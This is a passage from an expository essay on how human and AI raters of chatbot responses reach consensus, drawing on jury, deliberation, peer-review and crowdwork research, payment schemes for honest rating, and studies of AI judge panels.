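Results from large discussion events organised for research are more hopeful. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) analysed 21 Deliberative Polls, in which random samples of the public discuss policy in small groups. The data cover 5,736 people in 372 groups. Most groups discussed several issues, so there were 2,601 group-issue pairs.

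The researchers placed opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. They defined domination as a shift in the group's average opinion towards the initial average of its socially advantaged members. For example, if the group's average starts at 0.60, the men's average starts at 0.80 and the group's average ends at 0.65, domination by men is 0.05. If the group's average ended at 0.55 instead, domination by men would be −0.05.

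They calculated this for men, people with more education, people with higher incomes and people with all three advantages. Groups moved towards the advantaged members' opinion in 44.7% to 48.5% of cases, depending on the advantage, so they moved away slightly more often. Average domination was 0.008 for men, −0.013 for people with more education and almost exactly 0 for people with higher incomes. For people with all three advantages it was −0.015, the shift that would result if three people in a group of twenty each lowered their score by 0.1.

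On average, individuals moved 0.203 from their original opinions, about a fifth of the scale. Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other, and the advantaged moved slightly further on each of the three separate measures.

The design of the events may explain much of this. A moderator can invite quieter people to speak and stop one person from taking over. Participants receive balanced briefing materials in advance and can question panels of experts, so they encounter the main arguments on each side even if nobody in their group argues one side well. The group therefore relies less on its most confident speakers for information.

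Participants also give their opinions in anonymous questionnaires and do not have to reach a consensus. Someone who agrees aloud to avoid an argument can still record a different view afterwards. In Deutsch and Gerard's terms, this removes much of the normative influence while leaving people free to learn from each other. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) likewise links changes of opinion after deliberation to people adopting well-reasoned arguments, although the link varied with how the researchers defined a good argument.

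Two AI raters on a call usually have only one of these safeguards, written guidelines. They talk without a moderator, each knows what the other thinks, and they must finish with one label. Luskin and colleagues note that making a collective decision could change how a discussion affects people. They also did not compare the polls with similar discussions that lacked moderators or briefing materials, so we can't tell from their data which feature mattered most.

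Their measure also concerns social groups, not individuals. If a forceful woman on a low income persuaded everyone else at her table, the group might well move away from the opinions of its men and richer members. The researchers would count that as the opposite of domination, even though one person had decided the outcome.

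## Education, status and cultural capital among raters

Groups in the Deliberative Polls did not, on average, move towards the opinions of their richer or better-educated members, but a moderator ran each discussion and nobody had to agree. Two raters who must settle on one label have less protection against such influence. If the better-educated rater usually prevails, the labels will lean towards the views of people with that background, which makes the labels more accurate only if the education helps the rater judge the response.

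### What background adds to an argument

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used the term cultural capital for the education, manner of speech and credentials that bring a person social advantage. He distinguished three forms. Embodied capital is what people absorb over years, such as vocabulary, accent and ease in formal discussions. Objectified capital consists of cultural goods, such as books and instruments, which help only an owner who knows how to use them. Institutionalised capital consists of formal qualifications, such as degrees.

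Education, status and cultural capital can all influence a dispute over an AI response. Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit, and two raters disagree about whether the response is complete. One grew up speaking the language of the guidelines and quotes the relevant sentence from memory. She speaks without hesitating, subscribes to a legal database and mentions her law degree. The other rater understands the sentence but needs time to phrase an objection in a second language. The first rater's database and degree may help her get the law right, but her fluency and manner would make her just as convincing if she had misread it.

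Wen and colleagues' rule that raters must argue from the guidelines favours whoever reads and quotes them most easily.

A confident manner helps some people more than others. The Jury Expert's *Expressing Anger Increases Male Jurors' Influence but Decreases Female Jurors' Influence* (2016) describes mock jury deliberations in which the same display of anger made men more influential and women less so. A woman who copied a forceful colleague's style might therefore lose influence.

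### Why colleagues defer

Cultural capital describes what the advantaged person brings to the discussion, and status characteristics theory, which sociologists developed from research on small groups, explains why the others defer. A status characteristic is a trait, such as occupation, education or gender, that people in a society associate with greater or lesser competence. When group members differ in such a trait and know little about each other's ability, they expect more from the high-status person. They give that person more chances to speak, judge their ideas more favorably and defer to them more readily. The high-status person may share these expectations and so speak with more assurance.

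Anderson and Kilduff's dominant students earned their reputation for competence through their behavior in the group. In status characteristics theory, people expect more or less competence from someone because of a trait such as occupation, before the group discusses the task. These expectations can also affect tasks for which the trait is irrelevant, as when people trust a surgeon's opinion on a wedding toast.

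Hiding raters' degrees should reduce a graduate's advantage if the graduate prevails because colleagues expect graduates to be right, but it will change little if the graduate prevails because university taught them to argue well. A text chat under made-up names conceals age, accent and job title, but not vocabulary or grammar. Where every rater has a degree, as in Wen and colleagues' project, raters may judge one another by seniority or accent instead.

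### Class and education in the jury room

Juries offer the closest test of these ideas, because strangers from different backgrounds have to debate a case and agree on a verdict. In the 1950s, the Chicago Jury Project ran realistic mock deliberations with people from the jury rolls. According to Devine's *Jury Decision Making*, this work followed strong protests over the recording of several real deliberations in 1955. *Representation through Participation* (Cornwell and Hans, 2011) reports that the sociologist Fred Strodtbeck and his colleagues found that the jurors who participated most tended to be upper-class men in high-status occupations.

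The result for gender was less certain. *Jury Research in America* reports that men and women on the mock juries, which heard a civil case, showed the same patterns of status and behaviour as men and women outside the courtroom. When researchers tried to repeat the work with a criminal case, they got conflicting results on how much men and women participated.

Cornwell and Hans studied questionnaires from 2,189 people who had served on 302 criminal juries in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C., in 2000 and 2001. After the trial, each juror answered the question "How much did you participate in the jury deliberations?" on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a great deal). The average answer was 5.8.

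Jurors without a college degree rated their participation about a quarter of a point lower than jurors with postgraduate education. After allowing for education, the lowest and highest income bands differed by just under a quarter of a point. Both differences are small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. Age, gender, race, education and income together account for only about 1.5% of the variation in these ratings among jurors on the same jury.

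Cornwell and Hans found that Black jurors rated their participation about 0.4 points higher than white jurors did, after adjusting for age, gender and education. Earlier research on small groups had led them to expect a different result. The juries had to be unanimous, and on average about half their members belonged to racial or ethnic minorities, which may have made it easier for minority jurors to speak. But Hispanic jurors deliberated under the same conditions and did not report participating more than white jurors. Gender made no overall difference in three of the four places. In Los Angeles, Asian American women rated their participation 4.66 on average, and Asian American men 5.65.

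Nobody observed these deliberations, so the figures depend on what jurors thought counted as participating. Three remarks might seem like a great deal to someone who rarely attends meetings but very little to a manager. If so, the real gap between education groups would be wider than the reported one.

The essay raters who talked most but did not prevail show that participation also differs from influence. Cornwell and Hans cite a 2006 study by York and Cornwell for the link between jurors' participation and their influence on the verdict. That study also relied on surveys after the verdict, and people may remember a talkative juror as influential whether or not that juror changed anyone's mind.

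### Who leads the group

Jurors often choose their own foreperson, who leads the discussion, so the choice shows whom they trust before much debate. According to The Jury Expert, forepersons tend to have more education and higher socioeconomic status than other jurors, and socioeconomic status can have a stronger effect than race, gender or age on who is heard.

*Social Psychology of Selecting Jury Forepersons* (Deosaran, 1993) studied 12 trials with 123 jurors in Trinidad and Tobago. Four of the forepersons were upper class and six were middle class, which leaves at most two from the lower class. Deosaran notes that lower-class jurors also made these choices, even when they did not know the social background of the people they chose. Jurors can make such a choice without knowing a person's job or income. Cornwell and Hans cite research in which jurors inferred class from dress, speech and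 passing references to experiences.

A team of raters makes a similar choice when it decides who will lead a calibration session or write down the agreed reason for a rating. If the most polished speaker usually gets the job, a small advantage in conversation gives that person control over what the team records.

Cornwell and Hans offer two explanations for the advantage of higher-class jurors, matching the two theories, but cannot distinguish between them with their data. Other jurors may expect higher-class jurors to be more competent, or higher-class jurors may be more comfortable with this kind of discussion because they attend more meetings at work and in community groups and are used to justifying their opinions.

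People may speak less in a group without having been shut out by others. Winter and Clair (2018), in *Jurors' Subjective Experiences of Deliberations in Criminal Cases*, used status characteristics theory to analyse a survey of more than 3,000 real jurors, and found that most felt they had had enough time to express themselves. However, having enough time to speak does not guarantee that others will give a person's remarks due weight.

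Jurors deliberate in person, usually in a group of twelve, about an event that none of them witnessed. Two raters on a call have both read the response and can reread it, so they can base their judgments on more than each other's status.

### Medical researchers and invented scores

People who meet in person can feel pressure to agree, so jury studies cannot show whether some people are simply more willing than others to change their minds. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues tested this without having participants meet.

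They worked with a Harvard Medical School competition for short proposals on using computation to solve health problems. Faculty members from seven American medical schools reviewed 47 proposals online, with an average of nine reviewers per proposal. Neither the applicants nor the other reviewers were known to them. The experiment had these steps:

1. Each reviewer gave the proposal an overall score from 1 (worst) to 8 (best) and rated their own confidence and expertise.
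2. The reviewer then saw a range of scores, such as 2 to 5, that supposedly came from other reviewers. The researchers had invented it. They chose at random whether the whole range lay above or below the reviewer's own score, except near the ends of the scale, where only one direction was possible.
3. The reviewer could keep or revise the original score.

A control group saw only their own scores again. The organisers based the real awards on the original scores, so the invented scores did not harm applicants.

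Reviewers who saw invented scores revised their own scores in 47.1% of reviews. All but one of these changes moved towards the invented range, and 86.6% were by a single point. The control group made no changes in 30 reviews, which rules out the chance to reconsider as the cause of the revisions. Reviewers were about as likely to revise when the invented scores supposedly came from their own discipline (48.1%) as when they supposedly came from another (46.1%).

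Women revised their reviews 13.9 percentage points more often than men, or 12.5 points after the researchers allowed for academic rank, citations, confidence and other factors. By a rough estimate, given that 69% of the reviewers were men, men revised 43% of their reviews and women 57%. The most-cited tenth of reviewers revised about 24 percentage points less often than the others.

Some of these figures vary between accounts. Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from 'peers'* (2019), which covers an earlier version of the paper, gives 13.9% for the gender difference, while the abstract of the later version gives 13%. Both describe women as that much more likely to revise, but the figures are percentage points, and on the rough estimate above women were about a third more likely to revise than men. The number of reviewers is 277 in the news report and in the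 main text of the later paper, but 247 in its abstract. The control group had 30 reviews, which matches the difference, so the abstract probably counts only the people who saw invented scores.

Men and women differed in how ready they were to revise their scores. Pressure from other reviewers cannot explain this difference, because the reviewers never met. Only the staff who ran the competition could see who had changed a score, though Teplitskiy and colleagues allow that a habit of fitting in might persist even when nobody is watching.

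Men and women were about equally confident in their own reviews. On a six-point scale, men averaged 4.76 and women 4.66, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers therefore suggest that people differ in how they rank themselves against the colleagues they imagine. In line with this, women revised most often when few of a proposal's reviewers were women, and the difference from men disappeared when about 60% were. This measure is rough, since with nine reviewers one person changes the percentage by 11 points.

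By the paper's measure, the reviewers who held firm did not have better judgement. Women's original scores were on average 1.22 points away from the mean of the other reviewers' scores, and men's were 1.33 points away. Citations had almost no correlation with this distance. But a reviewer whose score is close to the others' can still be wrong, and the study had no independent measure of a proposal's quality.

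The women arguably had the better habit. Teplitskiy and colleagues argue that nearly all reviewers should take some account of competent colleagues' scores, because those scores contain useful information, yet reviewers left more than half of the reviews unchanged. The difficulty arises when only one side adjusts. If a reviewer who gave a 3 moves to 4 and a colleague who gave a 6 does not move, their average rises from 4.5 to 5, and the colleague's influence weight is 0.67.

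The gender difference alone would have a much smaller effect. Suppose a woman starts at 3, a man starts at 6, and each moves one point towards the other at the rates estimated above. Across many such cases, their average would rise from 4.50 to 4.57, and the man's influence weight would be 0.52. A consensus meeting could enlarge this difference because the raters must agree on one label. If men and women gave way in the same 43-to-57 proportion when they disagreed, the man's label would stand in 57% of cases. The experiment did not test this, and raters who can give reasons may behave differently.

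Reviewers lowered very good scores 64% of the time but raised very bad ones only 24% of the time. The researchers suggest that people may find it more embarrassing to have missed a flaw than to have been too strict. If AI raters feel the same, the harsher rater's score will tend to prevail when a project scores responses one at a time. This advantage is less clear when raters compare two responses, because a low opinion of one also supports the other.

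### When partners are too equal

A pair can also make the opposite mistake and treat its members as more equal than they are, which psychologists call the equality bias. The less accurate partner then has too much influence, perhaps because the more accurate one does not want to seem arrogant, or because neither knows how much their accuracy differs.

The cost depends on the difference in accuracy. If the raters' errors are independent and have variances v₁ (for the better rater) and v₂, an equal split has an error variance of (v₁ + v₂) / 4. This is lower than the better rater's own variance only if

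v₂ < 3v₁

Giving both raters equal weight is therefore more accurate than relying on the better rater alone, as long as the other rater's typical error is less than about 1.7 times (the square root of 3) as large.

Equal influence weights don't prove that a team works well. Two graduates might politely compromise even though one knows far more about the subject, and the same two might overrule a third rater who left school at 16 but knows more than either of them. In both cases the team has failed to notice who knows the most, and that rater has too little influence.

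### Labels that come from above

The two raters so far have been free to decide which label is right, but in paid data work someone else has usually decided what the labels mean. Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Discipline and Label* that whoever commissions the work puts their own values into the instructions. Drawing on a 2020 study by Miceli and others, they report that workers can seldom question the labels they must apply, and that people in the industry generally accept the paying client's right to dictate what the labels mean.

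A rating guideline can produce agreement that reflects neither rater's opinion. Suppose raters must mark an AI system's response as friendly if it uses the user's first name. Two raters come from a community where it would be rude to address an older stranger that way. Both mark the response as friendly because the guideline requires it, and the developer records a clear case.

Smart and colleagues are particularly concerned about the distance between the people who write the categories and those who apply them. Many data workers live in poorer countries, while the instructions come from companies in societies that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). The researchers use another of Bourdieu's terms, habitus, for the background of social life that shapes what people find thinkable. A category may seem so natural to its designers that they never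 think to ask whether raters elsewhere would apply it the same way.

Their paper is theoretical and does not measure how often instructions override what raters know. An imposed label is not always a loss, because projects that fit Coyne's extension model hire raters to apply the developer's standard. Even in those projects, the developer benefits from hearing that a rule produces absurd results. More is wasted when a developer hires people for their knowledge of a language or community and then gives them instructions that prevent them from using it.

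In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked thirty crowd workers to judge the fairness of short texts. For each judgement, the workers said which parts of their identity or background seemed relevant, highlighted the words that had shaped their reading and explained how the two were connected. Five of them also gave interviews.

The workers' answers varied with the text and often combined several parts of a person's identity. Some workers acknowledged the limits of their own perspective or changed their view as they reflected. A standard list of each rater's age, gender and nationality would not have shown which of these mattered in a particular case. The study was small and qualitative, so it cannot show how much social position changes ratings in general.

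Such reflection takes time and can be uncomfortable. Participants spent an average of 32 minutes on the introduction and two rounds of judgement, and the researchers noted the emotional exposure involved. Reflection would carry a further risk in a consensus meeting, where a rater who mentions growing up speaking a dialect gives colleagues good reason to trust them on that dialect, but may also lower colleagues' expectations of them on everything else.

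### When deference is justified

Suppose a user in India writes, "I passed out of college last year and feel nervous about interviews." In Indian English, "pass out of college" means "graduate." Response A gives interview advice. Response B, written as if the user had fainted, recommends seeing a doctor. A rater with a medical degree prefers B because it takes a loss of consciousness seriously, while a rater from Delhi without a degree prefers A.

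The medical degree would be a good reason to defer if the user had fainted, but it has no bearing on what the phrase means, which is all the raters need to settle. Status characteristics theory predicts that the degree may influence the raters anyway.

A rough calculation shows how a team could overlook the problem. Suppose the medical rater is right on 75% of medical questions and the other rater on 60%. If their errors are independent and each question has two possible answers, the medical rater is right in two-thirds of their disagreements. If the medical rater is right on 60% of questions about Indian English and the other rater on 90%, the medical rater is right in only one in seven of their disagreements on those questions.

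Always deferring to the medical rater gives the wrong answer in six out of seven disagreements about the dialect. If four-fifths of the raters' disagreements are medical, the habit still gives the right answer 56% of the time overall, which is better than chance and may make it seem reasonable. Deferring to whichever rater knows more about the question would raise the overall figure to 70%.

Matching the person to the question is harder in practice, because the medical rater may not realise that the phrase has another meaning. The rater from Delhi then has to raise the point, and may not bother if they expect colleagues to dismiss it. Once someone raises it, the team can check the meaning in a dictionary or ask another speaker.

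Some local knowledge is hard to demonstrate. A rater may know that a joke sounds contemptuous in their community without being able to point to a rule that it breaks. A colleague who demands proof will then tend to win the argument, particularly if the people who wrote the guidelines have never heard the joke. Accepting the rater's word without question is also risky, because members of a community disagree, and one person from Delhi cannot represent every speaker of Indian English. Independent ratings from several speakers would show whether the objection is common, which can't be judged from either rater's confidence.

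## Motivation, pay and time pressure

The rater from Delhi may know that "passed out" means "graduated" and still accept the medical rater's label. Correcting a colleague takes time, may annoy them and often earns no extra pay. The label therefore depends on what raters want from the discussion as well as what they know.

### Being right, winning and finishing

Raters who disagree may want to be right, to win or to finish. Suppose Maya and Tom disagree about another pair of responses. If Maya wants to be right, she rereads both and asks Tom what he noticed. If Tom wants to win, he mentions only the passages that support his rating. If either of them wants to finish, they accept whichever label ends the call soonest. One person can have all three motives in the same meeting, and the wish to finish probably grows stronger towards the end of a shift.

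The psychologists de Dreu, Nijstad and van Knippenberg (2008) draw a similar distinction in *Motivated information processing in group judgment and decision making*. In their model, epistemic motivation, the wish to understand a question properly, determines how far people look for new information and think it through. Social motivation, whether people act for themselves or for the group, determines what kind of information they notice and remember. The two can combine badly. For example, Tom might study a case closely but use everything he finds to defend his first rating.

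Scholten, van Knippenberg and colleagues (2007), in *Motivated information processing and group decision-making*, studied process accountability, which means making people answer for how they reached a decision. Epistemic motivation, the desire to understand a problem well, led to better group decisions because people processed information more systematically. Groups whose members began with different preferences also exchanged more information and made better decisions. The task had a correct answer, so the result applies best when one response contains an error that someone can find.

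More thought may not always help. In *Team confidence, motivated information processing, and dynamic group decision making*, De Dreu and Beersma use the model to predict that groups should do better with high epistemic motivation when a task is ambiguous and low when it is clear. If that is right, hurrying does little harm when one response plainly gives the wrong date, but more when the responses are close.

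The wish to be finished resembles what the psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster call the need for closure, a preference for any firm answer over continued uncertainty. Because of it, a rater with no firm opinion may accept the first plausible argument, while one who has already decided may stop listening. If Tom has decided and Maya has not, a deadline makes him harder to persuade and her easier.

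### How a persistent rater wins

In a consensus meeting, one rater who refuses to agree can hold up the label, so a persistent rater can outlast a majority. Suppose two of three raters think A is slightly better and would each argue for another three minutes, while the third thinks B is much better and would argue for ten. After three minutes the two give in and the developer records B, although a majority vote would have produced A.

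A fourth rater with a mild preference for A might not change this, because each of the three could leave the arguing to the others. After a few weeks, raters also learn which colleague never gives way and concede to that person at once. The meetings become short and friendly, and a developer who looked only at their length would think the cases were easy.

People may persist because they noticed a false claim, but also because they dislike losing or have nothing else to do that afternoon.

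### What five minutes cost

How long raters defend their ratings depends partly on whether they are paid for the extra time. Suppose Maya earns a fixed $2.40 per case and each comparison takes 12 minutes, as it did for Wen and colleagues' raters. She makes $12 an hour. If she spends five more minutes defending her rating, her pay for that case falls to $8.47 an hour. She also gives up the $1.00 she could have earned on other cases in that time, which she would keep by conceding immediately.

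Holding out could still earn Maya more if a reviewer later checks the labels and refuses to pay for wrong ones. She would have to believe that five minutes of argument raised her chance of payment by at least 42 percentage points, because the $1.00 it costs her is 42% of the $2.40 payment.

Shorter cases strengthen the incentive to give in. If a case takes one minute and pays 20 cents, a five-minute argument costs Maya $1.00 in lost pay. Giving in would cost her only 20 cents, even if she were certain that the reviewer would reject the wrong label. At the same wage, an average live chat in Chen and colleagues' experiment would have cost each worker 75 cents.

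If raters earn an hourly wage, the developer pays for the time they spend arguing, so they lose no money by it. But a daily target for completed cases would bring back much of the pressure to agree quickly.

### When pay depends on agreement

Pay can also affect ratings before any meeting. Suppose Maya thinks response A is better but expects 80% of her colleagues to choose response B. If she earns a 50-cent bonus for matching a randomly chosen colleague, she can expect to earn an average of 40 cents for choosing B and 10 cents for choosing A, so an honest rating costs her 30 cents. The same reasoning applies if a match earns her good standing with a manager instead of money.

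A rater who tries to match her colleagues acts only on what she expects them to choose, and she may be wrong. Suppose 70% of raters privately prefer A, but each believes that most colleagues will choose B. If they all try to match, they all choose B. The developer sees perfect agreement on B, though only 30% of the raters prefer it, and the raters see their expectation confirmed. This can happen without laziness or dishonesty in the ordinary sense, since each rater may sincerely think that the job is to predict the standard answer.

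Such expectations can come from the worked examples in the guidelines, a team leader's comment in a calibration session, or a visible feature such as length. Raters who assume that everyone thinks as they do will still answer honestly, but those who know they are in the minority have a reason to conform. For example, the better the rater from Delhi understands how her colleagues will misread "passed out", the more she gains by giving the wrong label.

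### What people who commission the work do

Some people who commission data work pay for agreement. *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 52 people who hired workers on online platforms for AI projects. Of these, 38 commissioned research and 14 commissioned commercial work, and 46 had used Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for a fee. The tasks they commissioned included labelling text and rating chatbots.

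Some interviewees treated the most common answer as correct and rejected submissions that differed from it, a check the researchers call majority consensus. Others compared submissions with answers they had written themselves. On Mechanical Turk, a rejection leaves the worker unpaid and lowers their approval rating, the share of their past submissions that requesters accepted. Interviewees set minimum ratings of 95%, 98% and 99% for admitting workers.

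A few honest disagreements can therefore lose a worker access to future tasks as well as a few fees. Suppose a worker has completed 1,000 tasks and has a 99% approval rating. If requesters reject ten of the next hundred, the rating falls to 98.2%, and the worker can no longer take tasks that require 99%.

Requesters also tended to blame unwelcome answers on the worker. They worried about "bad actors" who cheat for money, and although they often called data good, none of them called an individual worker good. Some workers do click at random to get paid, but a majority check cannot distinguish a random click from a considered minority opinion.

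The requesters were often vague about time and pay too. Eleven based pay on their local minimum wage, often $12 an hour, and the time they thought the task would take. Another eleven chose an amount that felt right, such as 50 cents. Only three measured the time in a formal pilot with workers. If a requester underestimates the time, anyone who thinks hard about a difficult case earns less per hour than the requester intended.

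Rothschild and colleagues recruited interviewees through the networks of their students and staff, and do not claim the sample is representative. The contractors that supply raters to large AI companies may work differently. The interviews show that agreement-based rejection exists, but not how common it is.

### The Consensus Trap

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a larger literature review, makes the stronger claim that the agreement developers treat as truth is partly manufactured "through the refusal to pay for dissent". On this view, workers agree because disagreeing costs them money.

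The researchers started with 30,897 papers from seven academic conferences between 2020 and 2025. A keyword search reduced these to about 3,040, and screening titles and abstracts left 489. The researchers read those in full and kept 346. Three of the researchers then grouped the papers by theme. This method is good at identifying recurring problems, but it does not estimate how much of the agreement in a typical dataset comes from fear of losing pay.

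The sentence about refusing to pay for dissent comes from the introduction and cites two works, neither of which seems to be among the 346. One is a 2015 article by Lilly Irani, which predates the review's period. The reference list gives the other as a preprint, and the review excluded preprints.

That preprint is Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, a study of people who label misogynistic hate speech on Mechanical Turk. The researchers interviewed nine workers for about 45 minutes each and watched them label. All nine worked on the platform mainly for money. One called being subjective "a big no-no" because many requesters withhold payment for subjective reasons. Another said his long record on the platform gave him some power to take his own stance. A third said she sometimes got into trouble for putting her values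 first, but also that she followed requesters' rules even when she disagreed with them.

These interviews support the idea that some workers hold back, but do not show how many labels change as a result. Workers needed an approval rating above 95% and more than 1,000 completed tasks to take part, so the study could not include people who had left after repeated rejections.

In a separate part of the study, 109 workers decided whether tweets were hate speech, and their agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.149. If they were trying to conform, they failed, perhaps because they didn't know which answer the requester expected.

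The same experiment shows that agreement with an expert can vary with a worker's politics when the subject is contested. Left-leaning workers agreed with the researchers' labels 70.3% of the time in that task, compared with 62.6% for right-leaning workers and 57.5% for those in the centre. If pay had depended on agreement, it would have varied with politics too. Hettiachchi and colleagues caution that expert labels for hate speech are not simply the truth.

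Later in the review, Munir and colleagues describe "performative alignment", in which workers suppress their own judgement and guess what the client wants. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022), one of the works they cite for this, offers broader evidence, though Posada also co-wrote the review. The study draws on 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients, mostly at three platforms operating in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina.

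One set of instructions included the line "We value your individual opinion," followed by a warning that workers who gave low-quality responses would be "banned and not paid". A worker in Venezuela explained how this affects judgements about hate. He said that clients, unlike a Latino, would not see a demand to kick out Latinos as hateful, and that they would mark his answer wrong if he disagreed. Workers at the Argentine company said that when they were unsure, they went by the client's interpretation because the client knew what the product was for.

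Most of these tasks involved images, content moderation or search results, but in one, workers chose the better of two lists of search suggestions, which is close to a preference comparison. Miceli and Posada recruited many of the platform workers through workers' online groups and personal referrals, so the people they interviewed may have had similar experiences.

Under Coyne's extension model, working out what the client wants is part of the worker's job. The harm comes when a developer asks for workers' own opinions, penalises unusual ones and then presents the result as what people think.

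Munir and colleagues also report that volunteers were 1.9 times as accurate as paid workers on specialised data. They attribute this to the volunteers' motivation in one passage and to their personal experience of the subject in another. If the volunteers differed from the paid workers in both respects, we can't tell from this figure how payment affects accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of conferences may favour Western and English-language research, and that leaving out other sources limits what they can say about industry practice.

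### Paying for honest answers

Economists have designed payments meant to make honesty the better choice even for a rater in the minority. One approach, peer prediction, goes back to a 2005 paper by Miller and others. The developer still compares raters' answers but does not pay them simply for matching.

Suppose the developer knows from past data that a rater who prefers A should expect 20% of colleagues to choose A, while a rater who prefers B should expect only 10%. The developer turns each rating into a forecast about one randomly chosen colleague. If Maya says A, her forecast is a 20% chance that the colleague says A. If she says B, it is 10%. Her payment in dollars is

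1 − (x − f)²

where f is the forecast and x is 1 if the colleague says A and 0 if not. If colleagues are honest, the average payments are:

| Rater's real preference | Payment for saying A | Payment for saying B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Maya still expects 80% of her colleagues to say B, but she now earns a cent more by saying A. The scheme pays most for the forecast that best fits her beliefs, and those beliefs take her own preference into account. The advantage is small because it equals the squared difference between the two forecasts, (0.20 − 0.10)².

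The scheme depends on strong assumptions: the developer must know the percentages, raters must share the beliefs behind them, and each rater must expect colleagues to answer honestly. If everyone says B regardless of preference, each rater earns 99 cents, which is more than honest raters earn, and nobody gains by being the first to stop.

A 2013 scheme by Dasgupta and Ghosh removes the reward for always giving the same answer. It pays two raters when their answers to the same case match and subtracts the same amount when their answers to different cases match. Two raters who always say B match in both comparisons, so they earn nothing. If honest raters match on 70% of shared cases and 50% of unrelated ones, they earn an average of 20% of the full payment per case. The difference between the two match rates is the numerator of Cohen's kappa.

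Raters can still earn more by using the same shortcut. If two of them always choose the longer response, and it appears equally often as A and as B, they match on every shared case and half of the unrelated ones, and earn 0.50. The scheme also assumes that a rater's own preference is the best guess at a colleague's, which isn't true for Maya. If she is sure that 80% of colleagues will choose B on this case, she can expect 0.30 for saying B and −0.30 for saying A.

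The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each rater for a choice and a forecast of how everyone else will choose. The choice earns

log(actual share / forecast share)

where the forecast share is an average (a geometric mean) of all the forecasts. Suppose the forecasts put A at 10% and 20% of raters then choose it. With natural logarithms, A earns log(0.20 / 0.10) = 0.69, while B earns log(0.80 / 0.90) = −0.12. The minority answer pays more because it turned out to be more common than people expected. A separate payment rewards accurate forecasts.

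Raters earn more under this scheme by answering honestly if they start from the same beliefs, treat their own preference as evidence of how common it is, and expect others to be honest. The original argument also assumes a large number of raters. With three per case, the share who choose an answer can only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1, so one person's answer can greatly change everyone's payment. Raters also spend time making a forecast for every case.

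Both approaches require raters to answer separately. If they can talk first, they can agree on what to report.

### Paying raters for consistency

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether raters agree with themselves rather than with one another, because two careful people may legitimately prefer different responses. In the paper's model, a rater handles some cases carefully and chooses at random on the others. Care takes effort and the company cannot observe it directly, so the company pays raters according to the result of the check.

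The researchers compare binary contracts, which have two levels of pay (for instance, with and without a bonus), with linear contracts, which pay a little more for each improvement in measured quality. Suppose a careful rater repeats their earlier choice 80% of the time, and one who tosses a coin does so 50% of the time. If a binary contract pays a bonus for at least 14 matches in 20 repeated cases, the careful rater would receive it 91% of the time and the coin-tosser 6%.

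Liu and colleagues measure how much less the company gains than it could if it saw the quality of the work directly. With n monitored ratings, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n under a linear contract and 1/√(n log n) under a binary one. Monitoring four times as many ratings therefore cuts the shortfall to a quarter with the linear contract, but only to slightly less than half with the binary one. No contract can make the shortfall shrink at a faster rate than the linear one does.

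This ranking depends on the assumption that raters can adjust their effort by any amount. Liu and colleagues note that earlier work by Frick and others found that binary contracts perform better when raters choose among a few fixed levels of effort.

The main advantage of self-consistency checks over majority checks is that they do not penalise a lone dissenter. But they can penalise people who are sincerely undecided. A rater who repeated 68% of their choices, as participants in the memory study did, would miss the 14-match bonus nearly half the time. A linear contract would be less harsh, because the rater would lose only a small part of their pay for having one match fewer.

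The check also depends on careless ratings being random. A rater who always chooses the longer response without reading either one will match every earlier choice and collect the full bonus.

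## Panels of AI raters

Language models cost much less than human raters, and they don't get tired or impatient or need a bonus to keep rating carefully. Developers increasingly use them as raters, either alone or in panels. A panel seems to offer several opinions, but AI raters often make the same mistakes, and when they can read each other's answers, they tend to switch to the majority's answer.

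### Rating alone, voting and debating

An AI rater working alone receives the prompt, the responses and written criteria, and returns a score or a choice. Its choice can depend on irrelevant factors, such as the order of the responses. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one of the stronger AI raters changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two responses swapped places. Some projects, including *TaP*, therefore run each comparison in both orders and average the scores.

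In a voting panel, several models rate the same case without seeing each other's answers, and a fixed rule combines the results. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a set of evaluation tools, takes the mean or median score and reports how widely the raters differ. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), each model judged a case several times, and the researchers combined each model's answers before merging the results across models.

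In a debate, the models read each other's answers and can revise their own. According to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), debates can end in a consensus, a majority vote, an average score or a vote weighted by each model's stated confidence. A developer can also add an adjudicator. In *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), a "meta-judge" either picks the best of the raters' verdicts or writes a new one.

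### Changing the rater in a legal dataset

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, tested whether their labels depended on the choice of AI rater. They had four language models answer 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, using only the passages supplied with each question. Sometimes the researchers left out the passage with the answer, in which case the model was supposed to decline.

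The researchers then built preference pairs in three steps:

1. An AI rater, GPT-OSS-120B, recorded whether each of the 2,400 responses attempted an answer. If so, it also judged whether the passages supported the answer, and whether the answer was correct and complete.
2. A fixed rule compared responses to the same question and passages. If the passages contained the answer, the rule went through these qualities in order and preferred the response that did better on the first one where they differed. If not, it preferred a response that declined.
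3. The researchers discarded ties, which left 1,220 pairs.

Three other AI raters labelled the same responses. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs from the new labels, 1,119 of the 1,220 (91.7%) kept their direction and 15 reversed. The rest presumably became ties.

Most of these pairs were easy to judge because only one response attempted an answer, which an AI rater can see without knowing any law. Of these 957 pairs, 99.8% kept their direction. Of the other 263, where the raters had to judge the quality of two attempted answers, about 164 (62%) kept theirs.

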